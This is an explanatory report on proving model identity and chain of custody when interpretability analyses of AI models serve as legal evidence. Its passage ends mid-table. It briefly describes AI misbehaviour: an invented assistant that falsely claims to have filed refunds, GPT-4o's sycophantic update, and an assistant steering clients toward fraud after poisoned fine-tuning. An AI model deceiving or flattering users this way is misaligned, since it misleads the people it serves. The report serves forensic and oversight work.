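# Chain of custody and model identity for interpretability evidence in AI disputes

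## What must be proved before an analysis of a model's internals counts as evidence

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it produces an answer, and its findings can become evidence. For example, a regulator who claims that a chatbot deceived customers might hire an expert to examine the model's internal computations and testify about them. The testimony concerns one particular model, but owners copy, compress, retrain and replace model files, sometimes within days and without changing the product name. Whoever offers the analysis must therefore first show that the expert examined the same model the customers used. Courts require similar proof for a blood sample or a seized hard disk, usually through a chain of custody, which is a documented history of who held, moved or altered the item between collection and analysis.

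Lawyers call this step authentication. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) summarizes Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence as requiring the party offering an item to show enough to support a finding that the item is what that party claims. The threshold is low, and the court decides separately how much weight the item deserves. For evidence that involves AI, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) lists the provenance of the data, the integrity of the algorithm and the continuity of the analysis as the things to confirm. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool for investigators that verifies the identity of its own detection model, so that each output can be traced to a specific validated version, though no court or practising lawyer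 has yet evaluated the tool. A model whose behavior is in dispute is harder to identify, because the accused party usually built it, ran it and holds the only copies.

### What a deployed model consists of

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Together they determine what the model computes. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training or later modification, so a developer may hold dozens of checkpoints of what the public regards as one model.

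When a user sends text, the model receives it as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate values the layers compute are called activations. They are specific to one run on one input, and they are ordinarily lost when the hardware reuses the memory.

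Developers can change a finished model in two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the weights. Quantization means storing or computing weights or activations at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits per number instead of 16. This saves memory and money but introduces small rounding differences throughout the network.

The serving configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an output: the numerical precision, the software, the sampling settings (which control how each token is picked), the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), any routing of requests between models, and the documents and tools the model can use. In a dispute, the deployed model means the weights and serving configuration that produced the disputed behaviour.

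### What an analysis of internals does

Most interpretability methods read activations or alter them. A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear or logistic regression, that an examiner trains to recognise a concept from activations. Probes work because models appear to represent many concepts as directions in activation space. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for this. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labelled examples. A few features can be combined to approximate any given activation, and examiners then try to work out what each one represents. Circuit discovery searches for a small sub-network that reproduces a behaviour.

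Interventions go further and test causes. In activation patching, the examiner runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, copies the activation of one component *k* from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the original behaviour returns. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score as

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

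where *M* is the model, *x*<sub>corr</sub> the corrupted prompt and *F* a measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. Both terms contain *M*. A large score is evidence about the weights that the examiner loaded, and about no other weights until someone connects the two.

These methods can mislead even when applied to the right model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes detect correlations. A concept that a probe can read may therefore play no part in the output. Sparse dictionaries lose information. The paper cites a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 degraded its language modelling to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism,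 and a third that found both partly right. Proving the model's identity does not fix these faults, but a court has no reason to examine them until identity is proved.

### The three links, in an invented dispute

In this invented case, a provider sells access to a hosted assistant under a single model name. In March the assistant tells some users that it has filed their refund claims when it has filed none, and a regulator alleges deception. In April the provider updates the model but keeps the name. In June, under a legal order, the provider hands over a set of weights. The regulator's expert trains a probe to recognise statements that the model represents as false, applies it to these weights, and reports that the probe fired during the refund assurances. The provider replies that the expert examined the wrong model.

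For the expert's report to count against the March model, the regulator has to prove three links:

1. The deployed model matches the preserved copy, which is the copy of the weights and records that somebody set aside as evidence.
2. The preserved copy matches the examined copy, on which the expert ran the analysis.
3. The activations that the expert analysed correspond to the disputed run, here the March conversations.

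Matching the preserved copy to the examined copy is probably the easiest match to prove. Both files exist at the time of the dispute, so the parties can compare their hashes, short fingerprints that in practice change if any bit of a file changes. A copy can also function the same way without being identical, but that is harder to show. Matching the deployed model to the preserved copy requires showing what the provider's servers were running in March, which cannot be determined from the June file alone.

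Activations are hard to link to the disputed run because the originals are almost always gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the accelerator memory that holds them as the most volatile evidence in an AI system, and consider recovery "largely aspirational" unless someone installed recording tools before the incident. The expert therefore regenerates the activations by loading the weights and rebuilding the exact sequence of tokens that the model received. The expert then feeds in the recorded answer token by token, instead of letting the model write a new one, and saves the activations at each position. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing commercial model services, runs recorded text back through a model in the same way to measure how surprising the text is.

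The recorded answer dictates every token, so the randomness of sampling has no effect. The weights, the precision and the exact input must still match the original run, because an error in any of them yields activations from a computation that did not take place in March. The input includes text that the user never saw, such as the system prompt, retrieved documents and any hidden reasoning. Even when all three match, small numerical differences may remain. *API-TAIL* gets bit-identical scores on repeated audits by processing one response at a time with deterministic software, conditions that a busy commercial server does not normally meet.

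### How the links fail

Providers have a motive to swap models covertly, because a smaller or more heavily quantized model costs less to run and customers who see only text struggle to notice the difference (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests for a named model) at three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with the answer patterns of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a gap in behaviour does not reveal its cause, and that a fingerprint match supports an identification without proving it. Their figures also do not cover developers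 who serve their own models. In the invented dispute, the provider could also swap models in June by handing over a checkpoint that behaves better than the accused one.

An update can break the link between a deployed model and its preserved copy even when the developer acts in good faith. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly fine-tuned version that turned out to flatter users. It had not proactively announced the update. Late on Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A transcript from that week labeled "GPT-4o" could come from either set of weights, and one from the newer set could come from before or after the prompt change.

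A date in a model's name does not necessarily identify the version that ran. In May 2025 Google told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the version labeled 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Software that requested the March release by its date therefore received the May release.

One conversation can also involve several models. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that this routing worked "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes similar routing in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which sent requests to GPT-5.2 when a classifier flagged them as suspicious cyber activity. Codex's response logs recorded which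 model answered. An examiner needs that kind of record for each disputed message.

Re-quantization is easy to overlook because honest providers serve the same model at different precisions. *API-TAIL* examined endpoints for two openly available models. It classed 26 as plain because they advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or stated no precision, documented no system prompt, and obeyed the user's temperature setting, which controls the randomness of sampling. Another 10 served weights at roughly 4 bits, inserted a system prompt, or ignored the temperature setting. A provider could in good faith preserve its 16-bit master file even though its servers had been running an 8-bit conversion.

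Someone can also produce the wrong model by mistake. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the files that a single AI system can leave behind: the base model from before fine-tuning, checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, the final model or a small add-on that adapts the base, compressed versions for deployment, and parts that engineers rewrote for production. An employee ordered to produce "the model" could plausibly send any of several of these. But Staeves and colleagues think that investigators can use existing forensic techniques to establish whether someone replaced a model during deployment, drawing on evidence such as deployment pipelines, hosting agreements and packaged software.

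Perfectly preserved weights are still no protection against a change in the serving configuration. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in March and April 2026, none of which affected the company's API or the layer that runs the models:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which it restored on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had sat idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the input for the rest of that session. It fixed this on April 10.
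- On April 16 it added a limit on the length of responses to the system prompt. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the limit on April 20.

Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. The March 26 bug is the most instructive for an examiner because anyone who rebuilt an affected session from its full history would give the model reasoning that it did not have at the time. The resulting activations would be wrong even though the weights were correct.

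### What investigators can reach

How many of these failures an investigator can rule out depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three levels by what the investigator holds.

| Access | What the investigator holds | Typical investigator | Use in the invented dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data and training configuration | The model's owner | Can compare checkpoints and analyse activations |
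| Grey-box | Logs, system prompts, retrieved documents, records of tool use; no weights | A business that deploys another company's model | Can reconstruct the input and much of the serving configuration, but cannot analyse activations |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and outwardly observable behaviour | An outside regulator | Can show what the assistant told users, but not which weights produced it |

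They treat the levels as idealized, since real access often combines parts of different levels. The regulator in the invented dispute, for example, starts with black-box access and in June acquires the weights, which are part of white-box access. Unless it also obtains the March logs and system prompt, it can run a probe on the June file but cannot regenerate the March conversations. The provider may well hold everything needed to prove all three links, but it also has the most to lose from proving them.

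Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify model version attestation as the missing evidence. This is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version and serving configuration that produced it, including the state of any documents the model retrieved. A version name in a log is not enough, because a provider can point the name at other weights. In their hypothetical case, an assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The regulator saves transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator's conclusions get a low confidence grade. The provider has the original weights and training data, and can trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence.

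The position paper identifies the need for such attestation but doesn't supply a mechanism. In its reading, the EU AI Act doesn't supply one either, although Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. If nobody made such a link in March, the regulator has to reconstruct it from whatever records and copies still exist.

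## Preserving the model and its records after an incident

How much of the March evidence survives until June depends on how quickly each kind of record decays and on who decides to keep it. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, copying the shortest-lived evidence first. The order in RFC 3227, a guideline from the internet engineering community, starts with processor state and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers based on the stages of running and training a model instead of types of storage.

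### What disappears first

The table is ordered from the fastest decay to the slowest. The last column shows how this order applies to an interpretability examiner who wants to regenerate and analyse the activations of a past conversation.

| Layer | Chance of recovery | What the examiner loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: activations, and saved results for earlier tokens | Almost none, unless someone installed recording tools beforehand | The original activations, and with them any direct check on regenerated ones |
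| 2. Assembled context window: everything the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved text | Good if the serving software logged it; otherwise it usually vanishes with the request | The exact input |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | Only if someone was capturing it at the time | Independent evidence of what the tools sent back to the model |
| 4. Host memory: the running state of the serving software | Possible in principle, but tools for reading it are immature | Evidence of which files and settings the server had loaded |
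| 5. Serving logs: requests, responses, routing decisions | Usually good if logging was on | The recorded answer to feed back through the model, and the record of which model gave it |
| 6. Retrieval store: the documents the model can search | Good, but the contents keep changing | The retrieved text as it stood, if the logs hold only references to it |
| 7. Agent traces and memory: records of the system's actions and stored notes | Good where the software records them | A way to tell a false statement from a failed tool call |
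| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Easy for whoever holds them, otherwise out of reach | Everything, because nobody can compute activations without weights |
| 9. Training data and lineage | Stable, but usually only the developer has them | The origin of the behaviour. Analysis of the finished model can still go ahead |

An examiner's priorities differ from this order. The weights and the exact input matter most because nothing else can replace either. The input is more urgent because a server may discard it as soon as it has responded. Weights can last for years, but the order reflects only how quickly data disappears on its own, and the realistic risk to an old checkpoint is that someone deletes it, either an engineer clearing storage or a provider that would rather not keep it.

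Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. Short-lived evidence is available only to someone who was already recording. Durable evidence, which is often the most revealing, usually stays with the provider, who may be the party under investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise an outside investigator to save timestamped transcripts and to ask the provider for disclosure early, before another update. No standard procedure exists for such disclosure, so the investigator depends on the provider's cooperation or on legal powers.

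Copies sometimes survive in less obvious places. Staeves and colleagues list backups and version-control history, which can reveal a system's state on a given date, and audit reports and test results, which can help confirm it. They add that third parties may still hold user data that the company has deleted. If the provider recorded its March model's test scores, an examiner can also repeat the tests on the June file. A clear mismatch would be a reason to doubt that file. A match would be weak support, since closely related checkpoints can score alike.

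### Handling a weights file

Digital forensics has a settled routine for evidence that holds still. Its main references include ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard on handling digital evidence, and NIST SP 800-86, a US government guide to forensics in incident response. Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarize conventional preservation as hashing evidence on acquisition, storing it immutably and logging every transfer, and they consider the same techniques suitable for weights. For a large model, the routine would look roughly like this:

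1. Acquire the files from the storage that fed the production servers, because a training archive may hold only the 16-bit master. The set should include the configuration files, any add-on that adapts the base model, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The investigator notes the source machine, the path and the time.
2. Hash every file before and after copying, to show that the copy is exact. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits takes up two terabytes, usually spread over many files, so the investigator also needs a signed list of all the files and their hashes. Otherwise a missing file could go unnoticed.
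3. Make a working copy and analyse only that. Interpretability software may convert weights to another format or precision when it loads them. The converted weights no longer match the recorded hash, so the examiner has to write down each conversion and be able to repeat it.
4. Store the original read-only, under encryption and access control. The parties may also want a second sealed copy with someone neutral, much as doping laboratories split a sample.
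5. Log each transfer in the custody record, with the names of the giver and receiver, the time, the purpose and a fresh hash.

The fifth step can conflict with confidentiality rules. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to make a provider switch off logging that could track the Commission's access to a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks). This stops the provider from watching the evaluation, but it may also leave the Commission's notes as the only custody record for that period.

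If people follow the routine properly, it shows that a file has not changed since somebody acquired it, but it cannot establish that the provider's servers ran that file in March.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the existing standards cover volatility, scattered evidence and chain of custody, but do not describe in detail the kinds of evidence that AI systems add, such as weights, checkpoints, training data, prompts, retrieved text, tool records and deployment settings that keep changing. A copy of a document store or an agent's memory therefore captures only one moment, and the custody record has to state which. Reproducing a model's answer is also harder than rereading the same bytes from a preserved disk, because even a faithfully preserved model may answer differently on a second run due to random sampling, routing or changed documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their own workflow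 as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Three provisions of the AI Act deal with preservation, all for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The first, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The article specifies what the records must contain only for certain biometric systems: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. That list does not include the model version or a hash of the weights.

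The second provision, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide gives the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, under Article 26(6).

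The third is closer to a rule on evidence. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate without delay. Paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 73* page forbids any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" until the provider has informed the authorities. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

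Paragraph 6 requires notice of an alteration, but a provider that has given notice may make the alteration unless another rule or order prevents it. The same paragraph requires corrective action, which will often mean changing the model or its system prompt. A careful provider would copy the weights and settings first, but the paragraph does not require this. The wording also refers to alterations made as part of an investigation, so a scheduled update that replaces the weights in dispute may fall outside it.

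None of these duties seems to bind anyone yet. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept the general date of August 2, 2026, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so Article 73(6) formally applies but probably covers no system before December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply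 by August 2, 2030 in any case.

The refund assistant in the invented dispute would probably not count as high-risk. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a power that may matter more in such a case. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order an operator to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. The power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, whether or not they are high-risk. The text does not mention weights, although "all data" seems broad enough to include them. Only the AI Office can use this power, so a consumer regulator with a complaint about refunds would need a power of its own.

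### How long records last and how long authorities have

Six months of logs looks short compared with the time authorities have to act. Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for documents or access to the model, or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years. The Commission has at most ten years in total, plus any time a case about its decision is pending before the Court of Justice.

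Article 19 governs the logs of high-risk systems, whereas Article 10 governs fines against providers of general-purpose models, who do not have to keep Article 19 logs merely because they provide a model. Article 19 may therefore never have applied to a provider facing an Article 10 fine, so the two articles do not show that the law lets that provider destroy the logs on which the fine depends.

Article 75c, another of the 2026 amendments, sets a separate five-year limit on the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises, some of which will be high-risk. Suppose one of those high-risk systems breaks the rules on a single day in March 2028. If six months is an appropriate retention period for the system's purpose, the provider could lawfully delete that day's logs in September 2028, even though the AI Office could open a case as late as March 2033. A retention order would prevent the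 deletion, but only if the Office learned of the problem before September 2028.

### The deleted ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York shows how preservation can go wrong even when both sides have lawyers and a judge is supervising. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting logs. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recalls that she refused to order wholesale preservation at that point, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats users had asked it to delete.

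On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to keep any output logs that it would normally have deleted from then on. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI objected that keeping chats that users wished to delete was an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, as reported in Mealey's *OpenAI* (2025). The court eased the order that October.

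The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the logs. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege in their motion that OpenAI:

- compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions after the lawsuit began, which made them unsearchable
- destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service that developers' software uses
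- went on deleting after the May 2025 order, and had to replace over a million conversations in the agreed sample as a result
- replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error

They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs show (or would have shown) substantial copying, and to tell the jury so.

These are one side's claims. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. In November, Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on the main dispute.

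The motion describes OpenAI's normal practice as keeping logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. An investigator who hears of an incident in the second month may already be too late for easy access. Substituting other conversations would also do more harm in an identity dispute than in a statistical sample, where a replacement can serve well enough if it is chosen at random. A regulator who needs the March refund conversations cannot use other ones.

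Redaction is a subtler problem because it can make records less useful as evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations with over 19 billion redactions, close to a thousand per conversation, and the judge called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. A reader can often follow a conversation with placeholders in place of names, but an interpretability examiner cannot rely on it in the same way, because a placeholder changes the input and therefore the activations. The examiner needs the original text, perhaps inside a secure facility, with only the material that leaves the facility redacted.

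### Retired weights

The May 2025 order covered ChatGPT's output, but even a complete archive of conversations would not let anyone examine the model itself. Weights are in some ways easier to keep than conversations. Two terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a weights file is not a record of users' chats, although models can memorise parts of their training data. The stronger objection to keeping weights is security, since every stored copy of a valuable model is another that someone could steal.

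In US litigation, the general duty to preserve evidence could extend to weights. The News Plaintiffs quote *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision that requires a company in litigation to suspend routine destruction and set up a "litigation hold" for relevant documents. If the dispute turns on a model's internals, the weights seem plainly relevant. But a hold cannot recover a checkpoint that the company deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Similarly, the Commission's power under the implementing regulation to demand access to weights is of no use once the weights are gone.

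Companies also keep old versions for their own reasons. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 only because it had kept a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included safety, research and the models' possible welfare, and had little to do with litigation.

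That promise would help an investigator, but it is voluntary, and "publicly released models" does not clearly cover an 8-bit conversion that ran on the servers, or the system prompt and software used with the weights. The same promise from the provider in the invented dispute would help the regulator only if the provider counted the March and April weights as two models, even though it sold both under one name.

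## Hashes, signatures and dated commitments to the weights

A provider that has kept its old weights still has to show that the file it hands over is the one it kept. Two checkpoints saved a week apart can have the same size, layout and file names, and nobody can tell them apart by looking at billions of numbers. Cryptography easily solves part of this problem if someone used it at the right time.

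### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one sentence or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half the bits of the output.

Two files can in principle share a hash, since there are far more possible files than 32-byte strings. SHA-256 is secure because nobody knows how to find such a pair. An outsider trying to forge a file that matches someone else's published hash would need around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A dishonest provider has an easier task because it can choose both files. It could search for a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, serve the harmful one and later produce the harmless one. That search takes around 2<sup>128</sup>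 attempts, still far beyond any computer. Researchers have built pairs of files that share a hash under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. An MD5 hash in a custody record therefore gives little protection against a party that prepared both files.

A provider can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from 32 bytes. But if the provider is secretly serving an unmodified open model, anyone could recognise the hash. Hashes of short texts, such as system prompts, are less secure because a competitor who suspects a certain wording can hash it and compare. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random value to the prompt before hashing it, and disclose the value only if a dispute arises.

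### Merkle trees

A single hash over a terabyte has two drawbacks. An examiner has to read the whole file to check any part of it, and a mismatch gives no clue about where the files differ. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both:

1. Divide the file into blocks and hash each block. A 1 TB model in 4 MB blocks gives 250,000 hashes, called leaves. At 16 bits per weight, each block holds two million weights.
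2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 125,000 new hashes.
3. Repeat until a single hash, the root, remains. For 250,000 leaves this takes 18 rounds, because 250,000 lies between 2<sup>17</sup> and 2<sup>18</sup>.

The root is 32 bytes long and depends on every bit of the model. To check one block against it, the examiner hashes the block, combines the result with the neighbouring hash, and continues upwards to the root. This requires about 18 hashes from the rest of the tree, or 576 bytes.

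With a hash tree, a provider could show an expert a single layer and prove that it belongs to a committed model, while keeping the other layers secret. That would rarely satisfy an interpretability examiner, since the activations in one layer depend on all the layers before it. The tree is probably more useful for locating differences. If two root hashes differ, the examiner compares the hashes one level down and follows only the branches that differ, which soon lead to the changed blocks. A few changed blocks suggest a damaged copy or an edit to one part of the network, while changes in nearly every block suggest further training or a conversion.

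Packaging and hashing a model takes little enough time and storage that a provider could do it at every release. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models inside secure hardware, describes a packaging tool that uses much smaller blocks of 4 KB. The company reports that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the storage a model needs, and that packaging and hashing the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

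### Signatures and public logs

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not show who vouched for the file. A digital signature links the file to the holder of a private key, who uses that key to sign the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models. The signer hashes every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer, lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that signing each file separately can let the files become inconsistent with one another. It recommends hashing extremely large files in portions and computing one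 root hash so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value. A verifier recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if all of them match.

If a private key leaks, a thief could sign a tampered model. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that expire quickly. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system proves its identity and obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and the signer keeps a proof that the log contains the entry. Anyone can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

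The log, called Rekor, is append-only. According to Sigstore's *Rekor* page, outside auditors can check that nobody has altered or removed an entry. A company can also watch for signatures that a rogue insider has made in its name. The operator of a log could show different histories to different people unless outsiders compare what they see. Google, which helped develop the signing library, therefore seems to overstate the protection when it says the log makes it impossible to show different users different versions of a model. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced the log's second version, described built-in checks for differing histories ("witnessing") as something Sigstore would add soon.

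NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the standard, reports that Google's model repository Kaggle is adopting it too. In all three cases, people download the models. A customer of a hosted assistant receives only text, so they cannot check a signature on the weights.

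A signature also does not make a statement true. The Coalition for Secure AI treats it as a claim by an identified party, which others may trust or distrust. In a dispute, that party may be the accused. The signature is still useful because the provider cannot easily disown it. If the provider in the invented refund dispute signed a manifest in February that named its assistant, it would struggle to claim in June that the name referred to other weights. The Coalition recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is also worthwhile.

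### Why the date of a hash matters

Suppose the expert in the refund dispute hashes the file the provider handed over in June, and the hash matches an earlier record. How much the match proves depends on when that record was made.

| Date of the recorded hash | What a match with the June file shows |
|---|---|
| February, at release | The file existed before the disputed conversations, so the provider did not create it in response to the complaint |
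| April, at the update | The file existed by April, but the provider could have made or chosen it after the first complaints |
| June, at the handover | Nobody has changed the file since the handover |

A hash made after the dispute begins still protects the evidence from later tampering, including by the regulator's own expert, but it doesn't show what happened to the file before then. Even an early hash shows only the latest date the file could have been created, because anyone can hash an old file.

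The date should come from someone other than the provider, because the provider controls its own clocks. A timestamp authority is a service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature rather than the model's hash, so that the timestamp shows when the signing took place. The second version of Rekor no longer returns signed timestamps, so the signer's software gets one from a separate service. Sigstore also tells users to keep the proof of each log entry alongside the model. Whoever preserves the weights should preserve these small files too, because the date may be hard to prove years later without them.

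If the provider deposits a commitment at release, in a public log or with a regulator, this prevents one possible fraud at a June handover. The provider cannot substitute a better-behaved checkpoint. No other file will match the commitment, so it must produce the committed file or admit that it cannot.

A provider could deposit the hashes of 20 checkpoints in February and, in June, hand over whichever one behaves best, since all 20 would have a genuine February date. To prevent this, each commitment has to name the product and the day the weights go into service, and the provider has to file a new one at every change. If the provider tests several versions on users at once, it has to list them all and record which users got which.

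Even a perfect commitment cannot show that the provider served the committed file, because the provider could deposit the hash of one model and run another on its servers. Ruling that out requires other evidence, such as a replay of logged outputs or hardware attestation.

### Degrees of sameness

Hashes test whether two files are identical bit for bit, but parties to a dispute may mean something looser when they call two models "the same".

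| Degree | Example | Do the file hashes match? | How to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | A direct copy | Yes | Compare hashes |
| Identical tensors in a different file layout | The same weights split into 10 files instead of 20 | No | Read out the numbers, arrange them in an agreed order and hash the result |
| Same function, different weights | Two neurons have changed places | No | Find the rearrangement and reverse it |
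| Same weights at another precision | An 8-bit conversion of a 16-bit file | No | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes |
| Common descent | Two fine-tuned versions of one base model | No | Training records or statistical comparison |

Saving the same tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, in a different file format, in a different order or with different descriptive text changes the file's hash. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing the tensors themselves "in canonical order", or hashing each tensor separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. The document is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which expired in October 2026 and is not a standard.

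The draft does not define the canonical order, and an agreed method would also need to settle other details. Software can convert a file from the 16-bit format bfloat16 to the ordinary 32-bit format without changing any of the numbers, because every bfloat16 number also exists in the 32-bit format. However, the conversion changes the bytes and therefore the hashes. The method also has to include each tensor's name and shape, because a table with two rows and three columns can contain the same bytes as one with three rows and two columns.

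If two files differ only in layout, an interpretability finding about one should hold for the other, since every weight has the same value and the same place in the network. Applying a finding to files that match less closely requires more care.

### Swapping two neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). The output is then

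$$y = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x)$$

where *x* is the pair of inputs, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the incoming weights of the two neurons, and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are their outgoing weights. The second column of numbers describes a copy in which the neurons have traded places, each taking its weights along.

| | Original | Swapped copy |
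|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of neuron 1 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Incoming weights of neuron 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Outgoing weights of neurons 1 and 2 | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |
| Activations for the input (2, 1) | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
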